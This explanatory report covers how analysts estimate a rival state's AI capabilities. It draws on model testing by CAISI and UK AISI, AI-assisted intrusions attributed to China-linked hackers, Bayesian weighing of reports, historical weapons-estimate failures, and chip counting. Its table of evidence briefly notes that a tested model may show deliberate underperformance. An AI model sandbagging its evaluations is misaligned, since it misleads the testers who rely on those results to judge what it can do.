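# Estimating and forecasting an adversary's AI capabilities from concealed and self-interested evidence

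## What is being estimated, and from what evidence

Estimating an adversary's AI capabilities means judging what a rival state's AI systems can do when that state controls much of the evidence and most of the people who report on them gain something from being believed. The practice comes from military intelligence, where analysts have long had to count weapons they could not inspect. The main case today is the United States and China, each of which has to judge the other's models from outside.

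Much depends on exactly what the analyst is estimating, as with the question of whether China has an AI model that can break into a defended computer network without human help.

### Released, withheld and fielded capability

Released capability is what an adversary's publicly available models can do, and outsiders can measure it. In July 2026, two government bodies that test AI models, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), jointly examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the network, and the testers gave the model its initial access.

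Withheld capability is what an adversary's unreleased models can do beyond its released ones. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that China operates models it does not make public, so the real gap with the United States "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest". Unreleased Chinese models can only make the gap smaller. It would be larger only if American companies are also withholding models, or if public scores overstate what the Chinese models can do. Both are plausible, so an analyst comparing two countries has to estimate what each withholds.

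Fielded capability is what the adversary's armed forces or agencies can use in operations. On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported that US officials suspect hackers tied to China of using an AI tool called Artex to breach several agencies' systems, including sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use. Beijing routinely denies such accusations, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). The report is weaker evidence of fielded capability than it appears. The US cybersecurity agency CISA found in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that tools of this kind add speed and scale but don't change the attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they target. According to The Asian Age's *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in FBI, CIA Breaches Using AI* (2026), officials have not established that the campaign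 differed much from earlier Chinese espionage. The evidence supports the conclusion that operators with links to China use AI to attack more targets faster, but it doesn't establish whether any of their models could get into a well-defended network alone.

An adversary can also field capabilities that rely on another country's models. Artex has no built-in model, and attackers usually connect it to Chinese ones, especially the cheap Flash line from the company DeepSeek, according to Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX*, a Vietnamese account of an FBI alert. But in June 2026, researchers at the security firm Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong from which Chinese operators had been attacking governments and banks. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the operators used a DeepSeek model together with Claude Code, a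 coding agent from the American company Anthropic. An analyst who tested only Chinese models would have missed what Claude Code added to the operators' capabilities.

Fielded capability can also trail far behind what a country's companies have built. Aaron Estes, a former US defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is getting from a prototype to a system that people trust in operations. The People's Liberation Army may well face the same obstacle.

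### Capability, intention and the passage of time

In its Annual Threat Assessment of March 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) judged that China is "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. That judgment combines a capability with an intention, and the two need different evidence. Chinese leaders could hold that aim even if their models were mediocre, and excellent models would not prove that they held it. The agencies separated the two more clearly when they wrote about Iran, stating a capability and treating the intention as a condition. They judged that, before the war of 2026, Iran had space-launch vehicles from which it could develop an intercontinental missile by 2035 "should Tehran decide to do so".

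Analysts disagree about how much weight to give an adversary's declared aims. Bick and Potter (2026), in *Recalibrating U.S. Intelligence Strategy for an Uncertain Global Order*, argue that American analysts have discounted them too heavily. Through the 2010s, many observers dismissed Chinese leaders' calls for self-reliance in semiconductors and AI, assuming China would not bear the cost, but Chinese firms then produced 7-nanometre chips at home. Bick and Potter also warn that leaders who are candid about long-term goals still misstate timing, scale and means, as Vladimir Putin did when he assured Barack Obama that Russia would not seize Crimea. If they are right, a stated aim for 2030 is fair evidence of where Chinese money and talent will go, but poor evidence of what Chinese models will be able to do that year.

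An estimate is a judgement, with its uncertainty, about what an adversary can do now, while a forecast is a probability about what it will be able to do by a stated date. The threat assessment does not separate the two when it puts the number of missiles that could strike the United States at more than 3,000 today and more than 16,000 by 2035. Better spying could correct the figure for today, which is already either right or wrong, but even a well-placed source could not report the figure for 2035, because it depends on budgets and decisions that do not yet exist.

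### Kinds of evidence

Analysts draw on six broad kinds of evidence, and an adversary can interfere with all of them.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What the adversary can hide | What it can stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sources | Plans, internal test results | Results that only a few people know | A loyal employee who poses as a defector |
| Intercepted communications | Orders, purchases, arguments between colleagues | Anything said in person or under strong encryption | Messages written for the eavesdropper |
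| Imagery | Chip factories, data centres, power lines | Whatever happens under the roof | Empty halls and decoy building sites |
| Open publications | Research, scores, tenders, speeches | Sensitive work and bad results | Scores on hand-picked tests |
| Direct tests of models | Performance on tasks the tester chooses | Every model it does not release | Inflated scores on questions the model has already seen, or deliberate underperformance |
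| Traces of operations | Tools, targets, methods | Logs, and the model behind a tool | Clues that point to another country |

The evidence in some rows is more expensive to stage than in others. A speech is nearly free, while a decoy data centre is expensive and may be exposed by closer inspection.

Direct tests do best on this measure because the tester picks the questions. They are most reliable for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because the developer cannot alter a copy on someone else's machine. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it ran the model on cloud hardware it chose and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out a faulty set-up. Such tests still give only a lower bound on a model's capabilities. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* acknowledges that its tests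 probably underrated the open-weight models slightly, because the testers made no special effort to draw out their best performance. Outsiders also cannot test a model that stays inside the company.

A developer's publications can mislead without containing anything false, because the developer chooses which tests to report. In DeepSeek's own figures, V4 matched American models that were about two months old, but on CAISI's wider set of tests, some of which are closed to developers, it matched one that was about eight months old.

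Traces of an operation provide a lot of detail but are weak evidence of who was responsible or which model they used. After an automated attack on Taiwanese government systems in July 2026, the Israeli firm Dream recovered an archive of 1,395 files. Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI* reports that the researchers could not work out which model had driven the attack. They thought a connection to China highly probable because the operators wrote to each other in Simplified Chinese, which another country's hackers could imitate.

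Human and signals intelligence agencies face a different problem in deciding whom to target. During the Cold War the decisive technologies came out of government laboratories, and agencies learned to watch governments. Bick and Potter point out that AI advances come from private companies, investors and universities, so state-centred collection may miss small shifts in talent or capital. They cite the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose performance surprised observers in January 2025. They propose mapping the networks of these companies, investors and universities alongside traditional spying.

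Beijing's mix of evidence differs from Washington's. Most leading American models are closed, so outsiders can use them only through the company's own service, with safeguards on. The American and British institutes tested such models with the safeguards off. Chinese testers who rely on the public versions therefore see less of what American models can do, and presumably have to depend more on the other kinds of evidence in the table.

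### Who makes the estimates

Intelligence agencies can use every kind of evidence but publish the least of it. US law requires an annual threat assessment. The National Intelligence Council prepared the 2026 edition with all the agencies, using information available on 14 March. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found AI far more prominent in it than in the 2024 and 2025 editions. But the public judgement on China does not include a measured gap, a test or a level of confidence, so readers outside government cannot check it.

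The testing institutes disclose much more about how they reach their findings. CAISI has an explicit mandate to assess the capabilities of US and adversary AI systems and the state of international competition. UK AISI has tracked models' hacking abilities since 2023. Research groups such as Epoch AI compile public results. Companies produce estimates as well as being the subject of them. DeepSeek has published its own view of how far it is from the frontier, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* reports that Microsoft named four Chinese-linked and two North Korean groups that use Artex. Legislative committees also investigate, and in 2025 the US House Select Committee on China concluded that DeepSeek had built its business at least partly on restricted American chips. All of these bodies have budgets, customers or policies that their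 findings can help or hurt.

Estimates of the lag between two countries' AI models differ partly because they measure different things. The lag is the number of months one country's models take to reach a measured level that the other's have already reached. For Chinese models in 2026, DeepSeek acknowledged a lag of three to six months, Epoch AI's broader figure was about seven and CAISI's was about eight, while UK AISI found four to seven for open-weight models on hacking tasks alone. All these figures describe released capability, so they don't measure the gap between two militaries or between the best models inside two countries' laboratories.

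### How much a report should move an estimate

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that some Chinese company has an unreleased model that can break into a defended network unaided. An engineer at a Chinese company then tells a foreign contact that such a model exists. How much should the analyst change the estimate?

Bayes' rule gives the answer. It is simplest in odds, where the odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false:

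posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds describe the analyst's belief before the report and the posterior odds the belief after it. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. In symbols, with H for the claim and E for the report:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(H | E) equals P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E), and the same equation holds with "not H" in place of H. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(E), which is usually the hardest term to judge.

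For illustration, suppose such a report would reach the analyst 30% of the time if the model existed and 5% of the time if it did not, because of boasting, error or a planted story. The likelihood ratio is 30/5, or 6. A prior of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 6 gives odds of 6 to 4, or a 60% probability that the model exists.

Counting cases gives the same result. Of 100 situations like this one, the model exists in 20, which produce 6 reports, and does not exist in the other 80, which produce 4. So 6 of the 10 reports are true.

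Choosing the inputs is harder than doing the arithmetic. After the same report, an analyst who began at 5% would end at about 24%, and one who began at 50% would end at 86%, so two competent people can read the same document and still disagree widely. The likelihood ratio also depends as much on how often the report would arrive if the model did not exist as on how often it would arrive if the model did. If engineers at that company boast so freely that the report would arrive 30% of the time either way, the ratio is 1 and the analyst should stay at 20%, however vivid the details. With the original numbers, the analyst would hear nothing 70% of the time if the model exists and 95% of the time if it does not, so silence should lower the estimate from 20% to about 16%.

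### Wording an answerable question

Estimation works only on claims specific enough to be true or false. The question "Does China have a model that can break into defended networks unaided?" doesn't specify who counts as China, how well defended the network is, or how often the model must succeed. An answerable version needs a date, a threshold and a test that would settle it.

UK AISI has built a suitable test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with hardened security and no deliberately planted way in. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took control of the network in every completed run and that an older one never did. For released capability, the question could become whether, by 31 December 2027, UK AISI or CAISI will publish a result in which a model from a company with headquarters in mainland China solves Zero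 Energy, without human help, in at least half of ten or more completed runs.

The question has to name the version of the simulation. Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error started the models further inside the network than AISI intended, and that AISI will correct it in later versions. The question should also lapse if neither institute tests a Chinese model by the deadline, since "no" could otherwise mean only that neither had run the test.

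The other two levels are harder to treat this way. For withheld capability, the analyst can keep the same threshold and ask whether any such company held an unreleased model that would have met it on 31 December 2026. No outsider can run that test now, though the company might later release the model and a record of when it finished training. For fielded capability, the analyst could ask whether, by the end of 2027, the US government will publicly accuse a Chinese state agency of an intrusion in which an AI system went from first access to administrator control with no human direction. The answer would depend on an official accusation, which Beijing would deny.

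Precise forecasts are valuable mainly because they can be shown to be wrong. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. That prediction clearly failed within the year. By contrast, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast that up to 2027 AI will "highly likely enhance" the ability of skilled attackers to find and exploit unknown software flaws. This forecast has a date, but it is hard to think of a result that would count against it.

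Making the question more precise also moves it away from what the policymaker wanted to know. Zero Energy had no security staff to respond to an attack and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. In Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the NCSC's Peter Haigh cautions against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. If a Chinese model passed the same test, that would be strong but inconclusive evidence that it could break into real networks. The analyst would still have to judge how much more likely a model with that ability is to pass than a model without it.

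## What past estimates of secret weapons programmes got wrong

The natural source of prior odds in Bayes' rule for a claim about a rival's secret programme is the record of earlier claims. Historians can now compare many past estimates with what the rival was actually doing. Western governments overestimated Germany's atomic bomb project and, in 2002, Iraq's weapons. They underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would build its first atomic bomb, and they also underestimated its biological weapons programme.

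### The German atomic bomb

According to the Nuclear Museum, many scientists on the American bomb project feared in 1942 that Germany was ahead, perhaps by as much as two years. In June, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that German atomic bombs could fall on the United States in 1943.

There was some evidence of a German project, but not much. Chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom in 1938, and according to HistoryNet, the Germans quickly repaired a Norwegian heavy-water plant after an Allied raid. The only use anyone could think of for heavy water was a uranium chain reaction, according to The New York Review of Books. Compton had seen no intelligence on the German project. He assumed the Germans knew whatever the Americans knew, and he was also arguing for more effort on his own programme.

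In fact Germany had a small research project working towards a reactor. In 1942, as the Americans moved from research to production, the Germans decided that a bomb was too large an undertaking for the war. Even their choice of heavy water was partly due to a mistake. According to OSTI, the US energy department's information office, a miscalculation by the physicist Walter Bothe in January 1941 led the Germans to rule out graphite, which would have done the same job more cheaply.

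British intelligence worked most of this out by the end of 1943, because it could easily follow the movements of leading physicist Werner Heisenberg and saw no sign of industrial construction. (A claim that a British spy reported the German decision as early as 1942 is thinly documented, according to *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects*.) General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, did not accept the British conclusion as final. The Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies into Europe, found the decisive papers in Strasbourg in November 1944.

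The original error was to infer that Germany had a bomb programme from its ability to start one. Groves's caution is easier to defend because, as Joshua Rovner points out in Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues' *Book Review Roundtable*, a false alarm would do little harm in a total war, while a missed German bomb could have been disastrous. That was a good reason to keep building quickly, but it did not affect how probable a German bomb was.

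### Iraq's weapons in 2002

The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 was the joint view of the American intelligence agencies. Its declassified *Key Judgments* (2002) stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and with moderate confidence that it would probably have a nuclear weapon by 2007 to 2009. The agencies put the chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 metric tons.

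The case that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme relied on aluminium tubes it was trying to buy. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy found them poorly suited to that use, and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought they were far more likely to be for artillery rockets, partly because Iraq had made so little effort to hide the purchases. The Energy Department still agreed that Iraq had restarted the programme, and only the State Department's bureau declined to draw that conclusion.

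The case that Iraq had a biological weapons programme rested largely on one Iraqi, whom CBS later named as Rafid Ahmed Alwan. German intelligence noticed him at a refugee centre in 1999, according to the National Security Archive. Code-named Curveball, he told the Germans that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making germ weapons, and US military intelligence circulated almost a hundred reports of what he said. His German handlers later told the Los Angeles Times that his information was vague, mostly second-hand and impossible to confirm, and that they had made this clear.

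American contractors apparently replicated the laboratory design and found that it worked, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?* This was weak evidence that the laboratory existed, because an informant who was making the story up could also have described a workable design.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no stockpiles. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and that the tubes were for rockets. The agencies were right that Iraq had missiles that exceeded the permitted range. But in 2005 the Silberman-Robb Commission, which President Bush had appointed, called them "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgements (quoted in the Belfer Center's *Iraq WMD Commission*, 2005).

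The commission called reliance on the informant Curveball the "primary reason" for the error about biological weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*. It also found that he had influenced assessments on subjects he claimed to know nothing about. Britain's Butler Review of 2004 concluded that officials had relied on the intelligence more heavily than it justified.

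The Butler Review also noticed that analysts were overreacting to earlier mistakes. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme was well ahead of what the agencies had believed. The 2002 estimate cited those discoveries as a reason to think the agencies were again seeing only part of Iraq's weapons programmes, so the earlier underestimate helped to produce an overestimate.

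### The first Soviet atomic test

The CIA expected the first Soviet atomic bomb about four years later than it came. According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), analysts gave a range of 1950 to 1953 in October 1946. By July 1948 they had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date, with mid-1950 as the earliest possible. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test, and again on 20 September, according to Burr (2009), although an American aircraft had picked up radioactive debris from the test on 3 September.

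Some officials expected a much longer wait for a Soviet atomic bomb. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, records that Groves thought it would take 20 years and that President Truman thought the Soviet Union would never succeed.

Analysts judged the Soviet atomic bomb programme mainly by its uranium supply. Pre-war geological surveys indicated that the Soviet Union had little usable ore, and the United States and Britain were buying up supplies elsewhere. The analysts based their timetable on the American project, the only one that had succeeded.

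The analysts also had good evidence against their view. From December 1946, a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal. The plant was soon shipping 30 tons of calcium a month to the Soviet Union, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Those shipments were enough to produce as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In June 1947 the analysts acknowledged that the calcium was evidence of two large plutonium reactors, but then set it aside because they thought Soviet uranium reserves could not support a project of that size.

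In reality, Soviet miners were already working deposits in the Urals, and Soviet engineers used ore that was often only 1 or 2% uranium. According to Burr, spies inside the Manhattan Project had saved the Soviets a year or two. Steury adds that they had the great advantage of knowing a bomb could work.

The failure in this case was in analysis rather than collection. Analysts trusted the geological figures over the informant, although the figures were old and incomplete and wartime aerial photographs supported the informant. In the same June 1947 report's worst case, Soviet engineers matched the American pace and had a bomb in January 1950. That date was only about four months too late, far closer than the official best guess.

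Afterwards the CIA's director told Congress that the error had been "a few months". He could say so only by measuring from mid-1950, the earliest date his agency had considered possible. The error was almost four years when measured from the date the agency had called most probable.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an agency set up in the early 1970s that ostensibly made medicines and vaccines. Western intelligence agencies suspected that the Soviet military was still working on biological weapons, but they had little idea of the scale and did not understand what Biopreparat was for.

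The best clue to the Soviet biological weapons programme came in April 1979, when anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, close to a military laboratory. American intelligence suspected a leak. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which several prominent American scientists found plausible. The dispute was still unresolved in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described a large programme that included work on antibiotic-resistant plague. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992 and gave a similar account of a programme with tens of thousands of employees at dozens of sites. Boris Yeltsin conceded the same year that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Some of Alibek's later claims about engineered viruses remain in dispute.

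The main failure here was in collecting intelligence. Vaccine plants and weapons plants use much the same equipment, so analysts could not tell them apart in satellite photographs, and for about 15 years no one from inside the programme had told the West what it was doing.

### Errors the cases have in common

In each case analysts judged the other side by their own methods. Compton assumed that German physicists would reach the same conclusions as he had. The CIA based its timetable for the Soviet Union on the American one. The United States abandoned germ weapons in 1969 after deciding that they had little military value, and many Americans assumed that Soviet generals would agree. Saddam Hussein probably wanted Iran to think he was still armed, but in 2002 analysts expected a government with nothing to hide to prove it. Germans judged the Allies by their own progress too. According to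 Time, the scientific head of Alsos told the Senate after the war that leading German physicists had thought atomic weapons were "a hundred years away" and that the Allies were even further from success than they were.

This kind of reasoning leads observers to overestimate a rival that is trying less hard than they are and to underestimate one that has found a shortcut.

Analysts also interpreted a lack of evidence to fit what they already believed. A lack of evidence makes a programme less likely only if the observer would have expected to see signs of one. In 1943 the British could reasonably count it against a German bomb project, because such a project needed large factories. In Iraq, analysts attributed the gaps in their evidence to concealment. This was reasonable, since Iraq had concealed things before, but it meant that the gaps were not evidence either way and should not have changed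 the estimate. Analysts of the Soviet bomb programme had no direct evidence of the Ural uranium deposits and took this as a sign of a uranium shortage, although Soviet security had shut off almost all useful information at the time.

The most damaging error in the Iraq estimates was counting one source several times. In the earlier illustration, one report with a likelihood ratio of 6 raised an estimate from 20% to 60%. If three documents repeat the same man's story and an analyst treats them as independent, the ratio becomes 6 × 6 × 6, or 216, and the estimate rises from 20% to 98%, even though the second and third documents add no new evidence.

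A shared assumption can weaken the evidence from two estimates that agree, just as a shared source can. British intelligence also relied mainly on the supposed uranium shortage when it forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951, so its agreement that the bomb was still some way off added little. Pasechnik and Alibek are a better example of independent corroboration. They had worked for the same organisation, but they left separately, three years apart, and went to different governments.

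### Why famous failures mislead

These cases are well known because the estimates were wrong, so they are very weak evidence of how often estimates are wrong. Legislatures and journalists investigate failures but seldom examine estimates that proved correct. Anyone who learned about intelligence only from official inquiries would therefore greatly overestimate how often it is mistaken.

The known record probably contains too few overestimates, because they are harder to discover than underestimates. An underestimate usually becomes clear when the country detonates a bomb, but an overestimate can go uncorrected for decades unless someone gets inside the country and looks. In both the German and Iraqi cases, that took an invading army.

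Tallying every past judgement wouldn't show how good the estimators were. Abbot Smith, who helped to produce the American estimates, tried to work out how often they were right and gave up. In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, he guessed that two decades of estimates contained at least 25,000 separate judgements. Most were too easy to deserve credit, so Smith thought a high score would mean little, and many others could never be checked.

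Instead, Smith listed important Soviet weapons and the dates forecast for them. He was defending his own office and chose the examples himself, but the list includes several forecasts that proved wrong. The table below shows the clearest cases, plus the atomic bomb, which is taken from Steury.

| Soviet system | Estimate made | Forecast wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | July 1948 | 5 years | 14 months |
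| Jet medium bomber | 1950 | 2 years | 4 years |
| Hydrogen bomb test | March 1953 | Possible within 27 months | 5 months |
| Intercontinental missile | October 1954 | 8 to 9 years | 5 to 6 years |
| Missile defence | 1959 | 4 to 7 years | 9 years |
| New missile submarine | 1965 | 2 to 3 years | 3 years |

The list covers only dates. Smith admitted that forecasts of numbers were worse, and he conceded the overestimate behind the "missile gap" of around 1961.

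### What systematic reviews have found

Alex Bollfrass, then a researcher at Harvard, compared declassified nuclear estimates with what historians now know. He reported in Good Authority in 2018 that British and American estimates were right well over 90% of the time, while continental European agencies were wrong half the time. He also found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s.

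Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist, found a different pattern. He reviewed American analyses of 16 countries thought to have sought nuclear weapons and concluded that the United States had overestimated nine of them, as Koch reports in *Weapons grade*. The two men probably disagree partly because they counted different things. Montgomery looked only at countries already under suspicion, and false alarms are concentrated in that group.

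Both errors can occur with a single country. In October 1964 American agencies thought that India could have about a dozen bombs by 1970, roughly two decades too early, but they gave no warning of its nuclear test in May 1974. Bollfrass describes both errors in *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, which compares American, British and West German estimates of the Indian and Argentine nuclear programmes. Clear overestimates were a minority in that comparison too, and having more information about a country's intentions did not in itself improve the estimates.

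Nicholas Miller's *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) covers almost 200 American judgements, made between 1957 and 1966, about which countries wanted nuclear weapons. Close to 80% of those that could be tested were correct. Based on figures in the *Online Appendix*, accuracy rose from just under half in 1957 and 1958, when most of the errors were false alarms, to about 87% from 1960 onwards. Events that analysts treated as certain happened 43% of the time in the early period and 94% in the later one.

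Miller also compared the agencies' probabilities with a simple rule that gives every country they had marked as an intelligence target the same average probability. The comparison uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability given and what happened, so lower is better. In 1957 and 1958 the agencies did much worse than the rule would have, scoring 0.520 against 0.243. From 1960 to 1966 they did much better, scoring 0.065 against 0.230.

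Miller thinks the agencies learned from their early failures. That is encouraging, but many of the countries he studied were American allies, such as West Germany and Japan, and he measured intentions rather than technical progress.

Officials' unaided intuition is much worse. Jeffrey Friedman collected more than 60,000 probability judgements from almost 2,000 military and civilian officials for *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). Statements they thought 90% likely to be true were true 58% of the time. They were especially prone to believing false statements. These were quick survey answers, so they probably understate what a team of analysts can do with time and evidence.

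### A starting point for AI, and its limits

Miller's 80% is a reasonable base rate for a yes-or-no judgement by an agency that knows its subject. It may be too high for AI analysts at present, because few of their judgements have been tested against outcomes. Their position is closer to that of the nuclear analysts of 1957 and 1958, who were right just under half the time. The record gives no firm reason to expect estimates to be consistently too high or too low. A forecaster who corrects every estimate upwards because of the Soviet bomb, or downwards because of Iraq, is repeating the overreaction that the Butler Review described.

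Errors in predicted dates are more useful when measured relative to the predicted wait than in years. In the table, the actual wait ranged from about a fifth to about twice the forecast. Six hand-picked cases are a weak basis for a rule, but an analyst who expects a Chinese model to pass some threshold in 12 months should probably take seriously anything from three months to two years.

Nuclear weapons programmes are an imperfect guide to estimating AI capabilities. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that private companies develop most AI. These companies want customers, so they release models that outsiders can test, which should make AI easier to estimate than a closed uranium plant. Bollfrass found that international inspections of civilian nuclear sites improved intelligence, and testing released models serves a similar purpose. However,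 outside testers see only what a company has chosen to release and can't walk through its facilities as nuclear inspectors can.

Other features of AI suggest that errors will be larger. Bollfrass found that estimates were less accurate for programmes that were large and complex, had a civilian side or relied heavily on imports. Chinese AI is a large civilian industry, and some of its chips come from abroad. A company can also train a dangerous model and use it internally without releasing anything like the radioactive debris that aircraft can detect after a nuclear test.

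An error of four years was embarrassing in 1949, but in AI it would make an estimate worthless, because the measured lag between American and Chinese models is under a year. The nuclear analysts took about three years to improve, and AI companies release several generations of models in that time. But AI analysts can find out within months whether a forecast about released models was right, so they could learn faster. For models that companies never release, they may wait as long for evidence as the West waited for Pasechnik to defect.

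## Counting what is hard to hide: factories, chips and electricity

A company can train a powerful model in secret, but it still needs chips, a building and electricity. Analysts can count these inputs from outside and use them to estimate capability. They usually estimate electricity from buildings, chips from electricity, and what a model can do from chips, so an error at any step carries through to the end. Allied economists in the Second World War were very good at this kind of counting. During the Cold War, the CIA also had to convert its counts into money, which it found much harder.

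### Serial numbers on German tanks

German factories stamped largely sequential serial numbers on tanks and their parts, and Allied soldiers could read them off captured vehicles. Suppose there are N tanks, numbered from 1 to N, and the Allies capture k of them at random. If the largest number they find is m, then N is at least m and probably larger.

The gaps between the captured numbers indicate by how much. Up to m there are m numbers, of which k belong to captured tanks, so m − k are missing. These fall into k gaps, one below each captured tank, with an average size of (m − k)/k, or m/k − 1. If the captures are random, the gap above the largest number should be about as big as the others. Adding one average gap to m gives:

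N ≈ m + m/k − 1

With four captured tanks, the highest numbered 60, the estimate is 60 + 15 − 1 = 74 tanks. The range around it is wide because four tanks are a small sample. If there were more than about 125 tanks, there would be less than a 5% chance that all four captured tanks were numbered 60 or lower.

Richard Ruggles and Henry Brodie, who had worked on the wartime estimates, compared them with German records in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (1947). These are their figures for tanks produced per month:

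| Month | Serial-number estimate | Conventional intelligence | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

The serial-number estimate was almost 40% too high in the first month and within 10% in the other two. Conventional intelligence estimates were between 4.5 and 8 times the true figure.

The method worked because the factories numbered parts for their own convenience and weren't trying to mislead anyone. It also needs a fairly random sample. If the Allies had captured only older tanks, their estimate would have been too low.

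### Pricing the Soviet armed forces

The CIA wanted to know how much of the Soviet economy went to defence. The published Soviet budget was little help, so CIA analysts used a "building block" method. They listed the divisions, ships, missiles and aircraft they could identify, multiplied each quantity by an estimated cost, and added pay, maintenance and research. For many weapons, they worked out what an American factory would charge and converted the dollars into roubles.

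In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of Soviet defence spending in roubles, and raised its estimate of defence's share of Soviet national output from 6–8% to 11–13%. Most of the change came from new evidence about Soviet prices, which showed that the defence industry was much less efficient than analysts had assumed. The analysts had counted the weapons reasonably well, but their conversion into roubles was wrong by a factor of about two. Defence was therefore a heavier burden on the Soviet Union than the CIA had thought, but Soviet forces were no stronger.

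### What Chinese factories can make

In 2022 the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment, aiming to hold Chinese factories at about the 14-nanometre generation (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips). In August 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei began selling a phone called the Mate 60 Pro. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made the phone's processor with a 7-nanometre process.

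Raimondo later said the news had upset her. She told a House hearing that September that the government had no evidence China could make such chips "at scale", according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s adoption of AI isn’t as great as Washington fears*. Officials had less reason to be surprised that SMIC could make the chip at all, because TechInsights had found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine a year earlier. Raimondo's doubt about scale was more reasonable, because taking one phone apart shows that a factory can make a chip, but not how many it makes or how many it has to throw away.

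In 2025 the argument over scale moved to Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cited a reported target of 400,000. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculated that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of the processors a year if they made nothing else.

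Kessler's figure now looks much too low. Huawei sold about 1.5 million Ascend chips of the two main types between early 2024 and the end of March 2026, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). Part of the difference may be silicon that Huawei had stockpiled from Taiwan, which Kessler may not have counted. SemiAnalysis had a different problem, because each AI chip also needs very fast memory, and Epoch AI finds that memory currently limits Huawei's production. An analyst who counts an input that isn't scarce will get a ceiling far above actual output.

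The dispute mattered less than it seemed to at the time, because Huawei was far behind Nvidia even on a high estimate of its output. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate it identified, and found that those chips would provide about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects the figure to be below 4% in 2026.

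To compare chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about 0.76 H100e and Nvidia's newer B300 as about 2.5.

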